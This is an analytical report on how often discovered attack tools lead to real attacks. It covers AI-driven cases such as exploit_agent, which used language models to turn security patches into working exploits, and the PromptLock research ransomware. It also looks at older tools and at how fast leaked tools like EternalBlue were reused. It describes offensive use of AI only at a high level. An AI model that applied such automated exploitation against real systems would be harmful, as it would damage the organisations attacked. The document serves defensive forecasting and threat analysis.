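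### "Using" and "planned to use"

Google wrote in its summary of the May case that it had identified criminals "using" a zero-day exploit. In the next sentence, it wrote that they "planned to use it" and that Google's discovery may have prevented this. Google repeated both statements when it announced the report on its main company blog. HotHardware repeated the first in the headline of *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* and the second in the article's text.

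The two statements are compatible if "using" meant having the exploit or running it on practice machines, or if the criminals had tried it on one or two real victims before the main operation. Google's fuller description mentions a plan, a report to the software's maker and an effort to disrupt the operation, but no victims. The exploit was probably unused, and a careful record would list it as "planned use, no known victims".

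Later comments from Google also suggest this. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said a new case from November was the first the company had identified in which attackers used AI to automate finding a flaw, writing the exploit and using it to break into organisations. The May case involved the first two steps. This is not conclusive, because her statement would still be true if criminals had run the May exploit by hand. Google also withheld the name of the affected program, so outside researchers cannot easily look for victims.

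### exploit_agent and the stolen data beside it

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a new case, exploit_agent, on November 16, 2026. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the tool was found on an exposed staging server, where attackers keep tools ready for break-ins. The tool continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security patch, and a model uses the difference to locate the flaw. The tool then drafts an exploit and runs it automatically, presumably against sites that have not yet installed the patch.

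The analysts could see AI's part in this without studying the coding style, because the tool was connected to several language models, including some that run on the attacker's own hardware, and its settings file had a place for the keys to model providers' services. A comment in Russian contained the instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so exploit_agent may be AI-built as well as AI-driven. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google used the Russian comments as evidence about the operators' language but did not name a group or a country.

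The server also held data taken from victims, mostly connected with French websites in media, entertainment and education. Other files included scripts for guessing passwords and for installing web shells, small programs that let an attacker control a hacked website. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had left behind. The operators already had victims when the analysts found the tool, so this was not a pre-use find.

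Two months earlier, in September, Google had written that it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. Like Check Point's statement about VoidLink, this covered only what the company had seen, and the operators of exploit_agent may already have been active.

It is harder to tell how much of the damage the AI did. Stolen data on a server shows that the operator had victims, but a password-guessing script could have broken into some of those websites without an AI-written exploit. Google states that the attackers automated both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". That covers finding a flaw and breaking in, but what the attackers did afterwards may have involved the separate scripts, and possibly people. Otto goes further than Google and describes an attack run entirely by AI. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of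 Technology, told Information Age that the system was "set up to go" from a published fix to an attempted break-in, which leaves open how often it succeeded.

If the operators had kept the stolen data on a different machine, exploit_agent could easily have looked unused. Researchers would have had a complete attack tool with some Russian comments, but no known victims. Check Point was in much the same position in January, when it had a complete tool and some Chinese documents.

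Other exposed servers from the same autumn also belonged to working attackers. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who had targeted an estimated 62 organisations, with a human approving the AI's steps. CyberInsider reports that Google found an exposed control server running Recon, an AI system for gathering information about targets. Recon later became a finished dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

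Of these tools, Recon comes closest to one that researchers saw early and then watched attackers start using. Even so, its operators may have stolen many of the secrets before anyone noticed the server. Researchers who find a tool on a server like these should check that server and any connected ones for stolen data before they describe the tool as unused.

### PromptLock and the missing criminal

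According to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), PromptLock was discovered on VirusTotal, where someone had uploaded versions for Windows and Linux. In late August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. The program sent fixed prompts to a freely available language model and ran the scripts the model returned. The model's answers also determined whether the program copied a victim's files or encrypted them. AI's role was clear from the program itself, which contained the prompts.

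ESET's announcement called the threat "very real", even though the company considered PromptLock a proof of concept. Two days later, ESET learned that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University's engineering school had built the program, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They called it Ransomware 3.0, which is also the title of their paper. They wanted to show that language models could carry out a complete attack for someone who could not code.

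An NYU spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that ESET had picked up the uploaded sample by mistake (*AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*). Infosecurity Magazine added an update to its story. Such corrections do not always reach people who read the first version, and a count of AI-enabled threats based on headlines could still include PromptLock as criminal ransomware.

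ESET's mistake was smaller than the headlines suggest. It correctly described what the program did and rightly called it a proof of concept, but it didn't know who had written it, and further study of the code was unlikely to reveal that. According to Tom's Hardware, ESET had described the ransomware as "in the wild", which normally means attackers are using it on real victims. ESET's discovery showed only that somebody had uploaded copies to a scanning service.

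If the university team had kept quiet, PromptLock might still be on lists of unexplained malware. Academics have good reason to identify themselves, because they want credit and don't want to be mistaken for criminals, but a red team may be unable to do so without revealing its client. Some innocent tools therefore remain in the count even after every tool with a known innocent author is removed. As a result, the share of found tools that lead to attacks understates how often criminals' tools are used.

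### Why existence is easier to show than disuse

A single copy is enough to prove that a tool exists, and other people can examine it. Check Point published digital fingerprints of its VoidLink samples, which let any company search for the same files. Talos and Elastic both later studied VoidLink, and neither doubted that it was real or technically advanced. The disagreements were about its date, makers and victims.

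Whether researchers can show that nobody has used a tool depends on how widely they can search for victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have secretly used 40 out of every 100 newly found tools. A company that can detect a quarter of those cases will identify 10, leaving 90 tools that appear unused. Attackers have used 30 of those 90, so finding no victims only lowers the chance that a tool has been used from 40% to 33%. If the company could detect 90% of the cases, attackers would have used only 4 of the remaining 64 tools, or about 6%.

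The real coverage is unknown and differs from tool to tool. Security products are common on office computers, but VoidLink targets Linux servers, which Check Point said defenders often overlook. A lack of reported infections is therefore less reassuring for VoidLink. Attacks are even harder to rule out with an AI attack tool that its makers have published, such as ARTEX, because anyone may have a copy and may have changed it.

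Case reports are also a poor sample for estimating how often AI-built tools get used. All four of these were presented as firsts: PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, VoidLink as the first documented case of advanced AI-generated malware, and Google's two discoveries as things it had seen for the first time. Security companies have a reason to publicise a first, because it brings attention to their research and products. The tenth AI-written password stealer, found half-finished on a student's server, may go unreported. If tools like that seldom lead to attacks, the published cases will make a found tool look more dangerous than it usually is.

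A case report is most useful to a forecaster if it states who looked for victims, where they looked, which version they looked for and when they stopped. Check Point provided part of this information when it wrote that it had seen no infections "as of this writing". People who compile such cases also need to be able to change an entry later. VoidLink would have been recorded as unused in January 2026. Whether that is still correct depends on whether version 1.0 counts as the same tool, and on whether the companies it was used against had agreed to be attacked.

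## Attack tools found in preparation before the AI era

Most of the AI-built tools that researchers have found before use are too recent to show what usually becomes of such tools, but older finds have a longer record. Between 2008 and 2023, defenders found four attack tools that each seemed to have a single owner: PIPEDREAM, COSMICENERGY, VPNFilter and Conficker. What happened to each tool next depended mainly on its owner, whereas anyone could use a leaked tool such as EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of.

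### PIPEDREAM and the missing crime scene

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, circuit breakers and factory machines. On April 13, 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Energy, the NSA and the FBI warned that attackers had built tools to take over these systems. Their joint advisory, *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*, describes programs that could find certain makes of industrial controller, change their settings and crash them. The tools automated so much of this that less skilled operators could do the work of experts. The industrial cybersecurity company Dragos calls the toolkit PIPEDREAM, and the threat intelligence company Mandiant calls it INCONTROLLER.

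The agencies named no owner and no victim. Dragos' *CHERNOVITE’s PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* stated with high confidence that nobody had yet employed the toolkit "for destructive effects". That wording does not rule out non-destructive uses, such as mapping the equipment on a victim's network. By February 2023, Dragos was making a stronger claim. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the company said it had worked with an undisclosed third party to find and analyse PIPEDREAM before anyone used it against a target.

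Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Dragos did not say where the tools were found. S&P Global (2022) reports only that an undisclosed partner passed information to Dragos. If investigators recovered the toolkit from inside a gas company's network, an attack may have been close, but a copy from a developer's server would be much weaker evidence of that.

Both companies inferred what kind of owner the tools had from how hard they were to build. In the conference talk *INCONTROLLER*, Mandiant analysts Kapellmann Zafra and Proska (2022) judged that a state had very likely sponsored the tools, because they were complex, took rare expertise to build and would be of little use for making money. The analysts called the evidence of a link to Russia limited and circumstantial. Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, told S&P Global that nobody would need such a sophisticated tool just to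 hold data to ransom.

This is Grabo's inference from capability to intent, and it is stronger here than for VoidLink, since few people build something so expensive to learn or show off. But the toolkit mainly shows that its owner wanted to be able to attack. A state may build such a toolkit for a war it hopes to avoid, and keep it for years.

The companies also described the likely targets differently, though neither named a specific site. Dragos believed that the owner had built PIPEDREAM to attack electricity and natural gas companies in the United States and Europe. Mandiant noted that machinery in many industries contains the targeted controllers, sometimes without its users knowing, and thought that the owner might have chosen those models to match particular sites.

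Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, went considerably further in Tech Newsday's *Few companies have visibility into their ICS/OT networks* (2023), calling the episode "the closest we've ever been to having U.S. infrastructure go off-line". The published evidence supports a weaker claim. PIPEDREAM's industrial tools work only once attackers have access to the network that runs the equipment, and the advisory reports no such access. Lee may have been relying on evidence that Dragos could not publish.

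PIPEDREAM was still usable after it became public. It controlled industrial equipment mostly through the equipment's normal functions, so manufacturers could not remove the danger with a patch. Defenders learned what to look for, but the owner still had the code, and Mandiant's analysts expected any attacker to customise it anyway. Dragos had reservations about going public, and explains in *Pipedream* that it released the report as the information "became public through other avenues". It argues that industrial operators often need longer to react than attackers need to exploit what they read.

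### COSMICENERGY and the training exercise

In December 2021, someone in Russia uploaded two programs to VirusTotal. Nobody reported them until May 25, 2023, when Mandiant announced that they were malware for switching off electric power and named them COSMICENERGY. Industrial Cyber's *CosmicEnergy OT malware linked to Russian emergency response exercises* quotes the company's analysis at length. Mandiant compared the programs' abilities to those of Industroyer, which attackers had deployed against an electricity grid in 2016.

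A comment in COSMICENERGY's code referred to a power-disruption exercise run by Rostelecom-Solar, a Russian security company, and Mandiant thought a contractor might have built the malware as a red-team tool for such an event. The CyberWire reports that the exercise may have been one held in 2021 with Russia's energy ministry or one held in 2022 for an economic forum in St Petersburg. Mandiant did not think there was enough evidence to settle the tool's origin or purpose. According to Dark Reading's *CosmicEnergy Malware Emerges, Capable of Electric Grid Shutdown*, it also thought somebody else might have reused code from the exercise, with or without permission.

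Dragos examined the same files and was much less worried. In *COSMICENERGY*, Wylie (2023) concluded that the programs were probably for training or for developing ways to detect attacks, and saw no evidence that anyone was deploying them. Coding errors stopped one program from working as found. The other ran, but its developers had hard-coded the settings for one arrangement of equipment. Nearly all of its code came from a public library, and the only important part that didn't was about 68 lines long. Its file name also contained a reference number from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which defenders use. A criminal has little reason to include that number, but someone preparing a class or testing an alarm might well do so.

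Mandiant still called COSMICENERGY a "plausible threat", because attackers often reuse red teams' tools. This is reasonable in general, but to reuse this one, an attacker would have to repair it, rewrite its settings for a new target and learn that target's network from the inside. An attacker who could do all this could probably have started from the public software library instead.

Mandiant also argued that any new malware of this type is an "immediate threat" to the organisations concerned, partly because such discoveries are rare. Rarity is a reason to study a find closely, but it does not make an attack more imminent. Dragos has the better case about this tool, at least for the version found on VirusTotal. That copy was already 17 months old when Mandiant announced it, and nobody can tell from it whether the developers later fixed the errors.

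Until then, Mandiant had normally seen such abilities only in well-funded or state-backed groups. Mandiant reasoned that if a contractor could assemble a basic version from public code for an exercise, more people could probably build one than defenders had assumed.

### VPNFilter and the early warning

VPNFilter was a network of hijacked routers and storage devices, mostly in homes and small offices. On May 23, 2018, Cisco Talos estimated that it included at least 500,000 devices in at least 54 countries and had been growing quietly since at least 2016. Its owner could use the devices to spy on traffic or to disguise the source of an attack. The owner could also disable them, potentially cutting off internet access for hundreds of thousands of people.

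Talos published before finishing its research. It already knew that VPNFilter shared code with BlackEnergy, malware that attackers had used against Ukraine. On May 8, it saw a sharp rise in infections, almost all of them in Ukraine, and a separate server controlled most of the Ukrainian devices. The timing of earlier attacks on the country suggested that another might be imminent. A second surge on May 17 strengthened the case for publishing quickly. Reuters' *Cyber firms warn on suspected Russian plan to attack Ukraine* (2018) described the infections as possible preparation for "another massive cyber attack".

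These signs were better evidence than a recovered file would have been, because Talos was watching someone gather resources in a particular country over several days, much as Grabo's analysts watched armies move. But a spy preparing to collect Ukrainian traffic would have produced the same surges and might also have wanted a separate server. Talos had seen behaviour that strongly suggested data theft from infected devices, so at least some spying was probably already under way.

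On the same day, the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors had obtained court orders allowing the FBI to seize an internet domain from which infected devices could fetch instructions. Restarting a device removed VPNFilter's most dangerous components but left behind a small program that would try to download them again. The seizure redirected those attempts to an FBI server, which recorded the device's address so that others could help clean it. Officials called this only a "first step".

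It is hard to say how much of the network this disabled. The daily number of addresses contacting the seized domain peaked at 14,966 on July 24, 2018, according to Shadowserver (2022), a non-profit organisation that helped with the clean-up. That is about 3% of Talos's estimate for the whole network, but Shadowserver counted only devices that contacted this domain. The count could be lower than the estimate because owners had already cleaned many devices, because other devices were using a different route to their control servers, or because Talos overestimated.

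The Justice Department attributed the network to the Sofacy group, and British and American agencies later identified its owner as Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. CISA's February 2022 advisory, *New Sandworm Malware Cyclops Blink Replaces VPNFilter*, reports that more than a third of the original infections were still present in January 2021. Sandworm showed little interest in them. It had been hijacking other devices with new malware, Cyclops Blink, since at least June 2019, 13 months after the seizure. The Justice Department also disrupted the Cyclops Blink network in March 2022, and later announced action against another network of home and office routers controlled by Russian military intelligence.

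There is one report of an attempted attack with VPNFilter after the seizure. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU thwarts cyber attack from Russia against chlorine station in Dnipropetrovsk region* (2018), Ukraine's security service said in July that it had stopped Russian intelligence from attacking a plant that supplies chlorine for treating water, and that VPNFilter had infected the plant's process-control system.

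Craig Young, a researcher at the security company Tripwire, told Information Security Buzz that the service had given too little detail to show which devices were infected. They might have been the home routers of employees who connected to the plant remotely. Ukraine had more infections than any other country, so finding VPNFilter near an important plant would not be surprising. The report is best treated as an unconfirmed claim of attempted use.

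### Conficker and April 1

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. It appeared in late November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network under one owner's command. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) puts its size at over 10 million Windows computers.

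Machines infected with the Conficker worm calculated a new list of web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. A coalition of companies and internet organisations, the Conficker Working Group, tried to stop the worm's owner from getting control of those addresses. ICANN (2010), which coordinates the internet's domain names, describes a containment effort lasting nearly a year.

Public alarm centred on April 1, 2009. F-Secure's *What we’ve learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* describes rumours that something terrible would happen that day. The date came from a new version of the worm, which was due to start checking a much longer list of addresses. This would make it easier for the owner to send orders, but it was not evidence of what the orders would be, or whether there would be any. No disaster followed. Bekker reports that the owner used the botnet only for a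 low-yield campaign of scareware, which frightens people into paying for worthless security software.

The working group thought it deserved much of the credit. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, collected the lessons of the effort. *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (Chapman, 2011) reported that nearly everyone interviewed for the study agreed that the working group had stopped the worm's creators from commanding the machines.

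That can't be the whole explanation, because the owner managed to install scareware on at least some of the computers and could presumably have installed something worse. Perhaps the owner only ever wanted a small fraud, or perhaps the botnet had attracted so much attention that a larger crime seemed too risky. The working group could not identify the author, which it counted among its failures, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*.

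### Why an infected machine is already a victim

VPNFilter and Conficker do not qualify as pre-use finds because their operators had already broken into huge numbers of machines. The owners of those machines were victims even if nothing else happened to them. The agencies that exposed Cyclops Blink also reported that Sandworm had deployed VPNFilter against South Korean targets before the February 2018 Winter Olympics, which took place three months before Talos's warning.

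ATT&CK classes the hijacking of other people's devices as preparation for a further attack, and defenders found this preparation early. The owner of a hijacked router in Kyiv was already the victim of a crime, even though any attack Sandworm might make on a power company through that router was still being planned.

Forecasts about such networks therefore need to specify the predicted event. In mid-May 2018, an analyst could have been almost certain that VPNFilter would infect another thousand devices by the end of the month, but should have given a much lower probability to its owner disabling 100,000 devices within 90 days. If a database recorded both forecasts as "VPNFilter will be used", the first would make the second look well founded.

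The existing infections make later attacks more likely. Someone who has hijacked half a million routers has already broken the law in dozens of countries and spent years on the project, while the author of an unused program may have done neither.

### The four cases compared

| | PIPEDREAM | COSMICENERGY | VPNFilter | Conficker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Unknown; very likely a state | Unknown; possibly a Russian contractor | Sandworm, part of Russian military intelligence | Unknown to the working group |
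| **Investment** | Large; complex custom code | Small; mostly public code with errors | Large; at least two years of growth | Uncertain; the worm spread by itself |
| **Signs of a target** | Particular controllers; Dragos suspected US and European energy companies | Settings for one equipment layout, perhaps a training site | Surges in Ukraine and a separate control server there | None; only a date |
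| **Disruption** | Public warning; the owner kept the code | Public report only | FBI seized a domain; many infections remained | Defenders blocked control addresses |
| **Later use** | None in Dragos's account of February 2023 | None known to Dragos in June 2023 | Unconfirmed attack on a chlorine plant; owner switched to new malware | One scareware campaign |
| **Time observed** | Early 2022 to February 2023 | December 2021 to June 2023 | 2016 to February 2022 | November 2008 to 2019 |

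The periods in the last row are not equally informative. A year is short for PIPEDREAM if a state was keeping it for a future war. Conficker has the longest record, and Bekker reports that as many as 500,000 computers were still infected in 2019. But its owner had probably lost interest or control long before then, so the later years are weak evidence of how dangerous it was in 2009.

### Deterrence, disruption or no intention to attack

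An owner who has a working tool may hold back for fear of the consequences, which is deterrence. The owner may instead want to attack but be unable to because someone has blocked the tool or made it too easy to detect, which is disruption. Or the owner may never have meant to attack.

These explanations predict different behaviour after the discovery. An owner whose plans were disrupted would try to rebuild. A deterred owner would keep the tool working and might use it if the stakes changed. Someone who built a tool for an exercise would abandon it after the exercise.

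Disruption describes the VPNFilter case best, because Sandworm built a replacement. Exposing the network may have mattered more than seizing its domain, since Sandworm also neglected the remaining infections. The replacement shows that Sandworm wanted a network of this kind, but not that it had planned to attack Ukraine with VPNFilter in the spring of 2018. Talos may therefore have prevented an attack or interrupted a spying operation. This is another case of the warning paradox, and nobody has published the orders or messages that could resolve it.

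COSMICENERGY looks most like a tool built without any intention to attack. The comment, the file name and the poor state of the code all suggest this. Confirmation from Rostelecom-Solar would be stronger evidence, like the confirmation that the university team behind PromptLock gave when it came forward.

PIPEDREAM is the hardest case. Cybersecurity Dive notes that President Biden had repeatedly warned of a robust response to any attack on the United States or its NATO allies. If Russia owned the toolkit, those warnings could explain equally well why it did not use the toolkit before the discovery and why it did not use it afterward.

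Russia's record elsewhere gives this some support. Mandiant's talk pairs PIPEDREAM with a new version of Industroyer from the same year, which attackers did deploy against an electricity supply in Ukraine, a country outside NATO and already at war with Russia. Deterrence would predict that a state uses such malware on an enemy but not on a nuclear-armed alliance. Yet the argument depends on Russia owning PIPEDREAM, for which Mandiant had only circumstantial evidence. The public record would also look the same if the owner lacked access to the right networks or was waiting for a crisis.

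Four cases are also too few to show how often such tools lead to the attack that people fear. If none of the four did, leaving aside the claim about the chlorine plant, a true rate as high as 50% seems unlikely, because four cases without an attack would then happen only about 6% of the time. But the same result would happen 41% of the time at a true rate of 20%, and 81% of the time at 5%. That makes it only about twice as likely at 5% as at 20%, which is weak evidence for choosing between those rates. The calculation also assumes that the four cases are comparable and ignores efforts to stop the attacks, which may have lowered their number.

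Malware for industrial systems can't yet provide a better rate either. Dragos counted PIPEDREAM as only the seventh known example, and told S&P Global that it was the first state-sponsored one the company had identified before deployment. Researchers usually learn about these tools because somebody has used them, so a high rate of use among the known examples is little evidence about the ones that states have built and kept hidden.

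## How quickly leaked attack tools were reused before the AI era

Once an attack tool leaks, a forecaster has to consider everyone who might have a copy, not just its owner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 people download a leaked tool and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking somebody with it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 95%, whatever the tool's author intended. The chance would be lower if they all faced the same obstacle, such as a bug in the code. This reasoning also applies to tools that their makers publish on purpose, such as the AI attack tool ARTEX.

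The lag from leak to reuse is the time between a tool's release and the first documented attack by someone who got it from that release. This is an upper limit on the actual lag, because attackers may have used the tool earlier without anyone noticing.

### EternalBlue: four days or four weeks

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in the Windows software for sharing files over a network. Microsoft patched the flaw on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with other NSA tools. It was the group's fifth and most damaging leak, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). The files included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an attacker return to a machine and install other software.

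Attackers were using the leaked tools within four days. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, saw a respected member of a Russian-speaking criminal forum post a detailed tutorial on them three days after the leak. An internet-wide scan the next day found DoublePulsar on 30,626 machines, according to Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants*. The same scanners found it on 56,586 machines on April 21. Another firm, BinaryEdge, counted 106,410 that day and 183,107 on April 24, SC Magazine reported. BinaryEdge's count for April 21 was almost twice the other firm's, but both saw rapid growth.

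The earliest known attack to make money from the leak installed Adylkuzz, a coin miner that used victims' computers to earn cryptocurrency. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates the start of the campaign to May 2 at the latest and possibly to April 24, although the company wasn't sure that its April 24 sample had arrived through EternalBlue. Three of the attackers' payment addresses received more than $43,000 in total.

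Proofpoint researchers discovered Adylkuzz when they put a vulnerable computer online to catch different malware. Adylkuzz infected it within 20 minutes. Adylkuzz is a coin miner and leaves no ransom note, so victims may notice only that their computers have slowed down.

The researchers were hoping to catch WannaCry, a worm that spread ransomware to more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries. It began spreading on May 12, which was 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. Within weeks, Cisco Talos found two more kinds of malware, Uiwix and EternalRocks, using the leaked exploits. The destructive NotPetya attack followed in late June. Attackers had begun installing the leaked backdoor within four days, so the four-week lag before the first famous attack overstates how long they took to reuse the leaked tools.

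Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the leak. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) connects the group to China. The group was using DoublePulsar by March 2016, and its versions of the tools differed from the leaked ones, so it probably had another source. A few capable groups may already have a tool by the time a leak makes it available to everyone.

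### Hacking Team: criminals with everything else in place

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spying software. On July 5, 2015, an unknown hacker announced on Twitter that they had broken into its network, then posted its internal tools and messages. According to *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015), the files contained exploits for two unpatched flaws in Adobe Flash, a browser plug-in then widely used for video and games.

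Criminals put the first Flash exploit into exploit kits, programs that try several exploits on each visitor to a malicious web page. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* names six kits that adopted it and reports that the security company F-Secure saw Flash attacks rise from July 6. SecurityWeek reported that criminals were already using three of the kits before Adobe released its patch on July 8, in some cases to install ransomware. The lag between the leak and criminal use was therefore one to three days.

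The leaked exploit was only a proof of concept that opened the computer's calculator. Its detailed instructions probably helped criminals adapt it, according to a news report republished by Vulners, a database of software flaws. The kits' operators already had malicious web pages, visitors and ransomware, so they lacked only the exploit.

F-Secure saw the attacks decline about two days after the patch. People may have updated Flash, or criminals may have moved on to the second flaw, which researchers found in the leaked files a few days after the first, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days*. Moran and Koehl found that several independent espionage groups also quickly picked up the two exploits.

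### Mirai: first use, reuse and spread

Mirai was a botnet of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. It infected them by trying common factory passwords, and its owners used them to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) dates the first infections to August 1, 2016. In September, Mirai attacked the French hosting company OVH and the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. Its source code appeared on a hacking forum on September 30, after Mirai had been in use for 60 days.

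By mid-October, newer botnets built on the code had overtaken the original. On October 21, three weeks after the release, one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the attack to a group of control servers that shared no infrastructure with the original botnet's. They found no sign that the attacking botnet's operators had developed the malware further, but by one measure it became the largest Mirai botnet.

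The attacker probably didn't intend to take down much of the web. The commands sent to the botnet also targeted PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the harm to Dyn's other customers was incidental. An analyst who looked only for people with a motive to attack Amazon or Netflix would have missed this attacker.

By the end of February 2017, the researchers had identified 33 separate groups of control servers and 48 different password lists. They could not show that each group had a different operator. The number of infected devices did not grow in the same way. It was between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, before the release, and reached 600,000 only briefly in late November, after somebody added an exploit for home routers. By February, it had fallen to about 100,000.

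Releasing Mirai's code greatly increased the number of botnets, but a count of variants would exaggerate how much their combined power grew, partly because their operators were competing for the same devices. Mirai deleted rival malware from the machines it infected, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control-server addresses.

### Two ransomware leaks, a year apart

Criminals began using Babuk ransomware in January 2021, and one of its operators leaked the source code that September, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. The leak included a version for ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual servers on one physical machine. An attacker who encrypts that machine's files can disable all those servers at once.

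SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research team, saw few signs of reuse through early 2022 beyond a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and occasional new Windows ransomware. In April 2022, an ESXi program appeared from Conti, a large ransomware group that had struggled to get an earlier one working. In May, Trend Micro's *New Linux-based ransomware Cheerscrypt targets EXSi devices* described a program based on Babuk's code that the company had detected in multiple attacks. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* counts ten Babuk-related families of ESXi ransomware that emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023.

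The lag for the ESXi version was about seven months. Some of that time may have passed before anyone noticed the reuse, since SentinelLABS says researchers concentrate on Windows and can miss trends on Linux. Either way, an analyst who stopped watching in February 2022 would have concluded that the leak hardly mattered. Statisticians call it censoring when observation stops before the event has had time to happen.

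The count of ten may also include programs that weren't built from the leaked code. One resembles ESXi ransomware from the REvil group, which was already using such ransomware in June 2021, three months before the leak. SentinelLABS suggests that several groups may have hired the same developer, or that there were smaller leaks earlier. Similar code can show that two programs are related, but not which came first or how the code passed between groups.

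The leaked builder for LockBit 3.0, a program that produces finished ransomware with settings the user chooses, was reused much faster. A developer working for the LockBit ransomware group leaked it on September 21, 2022, according to RH-ISAC's *LockBit 3.0 Builder Code Leak Technical Analysis*. "Immediately after" the leak, investigators at the security company Kaspersky found that an intruder using the name National Hazard Agency had encrypted an organisation's critical systems with LockBit 3.0. Kaspersky's report, in the copy on Vulners, also links to a Twitter post from September 26 about the Bl00dy gang's use of the builder, which puts the lag at five days or less.

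Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* analyses 396 LockBit samples. The leaked builders had produced 312 of them, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*. In 77 samples, the ransom note did not mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made them. It is harder to tell who made the remaining samples, because LockBit's own members could use the same builder and an outsider could keep the LockBit name to frighten victims. The number of samples is also not the number of attacks, since one attacker can make several samples.

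The leak also made action against LockBit itself less effective. Kaspersky later found that existing decryption tools could not recover files encrypted by independent groups, because each group held its own keys.

### BlueKeep: the worm that never came

BlueKeep is a flaw in the remote desktop feature of older Windows versions. Microsoft patched it on May 14, 2019. An attacker could exploit it without a password or any action by the user, so malware could spread through it automatically, as WannaCry had through the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Microsoft warned in *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) that attackers were "highly likely" to write an exploit for BlueKeep and add it to their malware.

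Two weeks later, no worm had appeared. Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) pointed out that WannaCry came almost two months after the patch for EternalBlue. It conceded that malware might never use BlueKeep, but added, "that's not the way to bet." On June 4, the NSA's *Patch Remote Desktop Services on Legacy Versions of Windows* (2019) said it was likely "only a matter of time" before tools for exploiting the flaw were widely available.

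A public exploit came out on September 6 as an add-on for Metasploit, a popular framework for legitimate security testing. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks, explained* (2019) reports that crashes of the remote desktop service then rose from 10 a day to 100. People testing the exploit on their own machines could have caused some of those crashes. Clearer evidence came on October 23, when the researcher Kevin Beaumont's honeypots, decoy computers put online to attract attackers, began crashing. This was 47 days after the exploit's release and more than five months after the patch.

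The attackers were installing a coin miner. They had run a similar campaign in September, apparently without BlueKeep, and then added the exploit to their existing methods. Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) attributes the attacks to a low-level actor with off-the-shelf testing tools. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact*, nearly everyone in the security community had expected a worm, but none had appeared.

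A shortage of targets doesn't explain this. In May, Microsoft cited reports of nearly one million vulnerable computers connected directly to the internet. In November, ITPro's *First mass BlueKeep exploitation spotted in the wild* put the figure at more than 724,000, about three times as many as WannaCry had infected.

Kryptos Logic suggested that attackers felt they had only one chance to use the flaw on a large scale and were each waiting for someone else to go first. That is a guess, and there is better evidence for another explanation, that the public exploit was unreliable. It often crashed the target, and a crashed computer can't spread a worm. But a skilled group could have written a better exploit, and it remains unclear why none did so for a worm.

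The official warnings were partly right, since attackers did combine an exploit with malware and tools did become widely available. The prediction that failed relied on EternalBlue as a guide, and one earlier case is a very small sample. Neither Microsoft nor the NSA gave a probability or a deadline, so it is hard to say how wrong they were. BlueKeep remained useful to attackers for years. AhnLab, a South Korean security company, found that hackers linked to the Kimsuky espionage group had used it to break into systems and record what people typed, in a campaign that began in October 2023.

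### What shortened the lag

| Tool | Use before release | Public release | First documented reuse | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | Probably by the company's customers | July 5, 2015 | July 6–8, 2015 | 1–3 days |
| Mirai | From August 2016 | September 30, 2016 | Mid-October 2016 | About 2 weeks |
| EternalBlue and DoublePulsar | DoublePulsar by March 2016 | April 14, 2017 | April 18, 2017 | 4 days or less |
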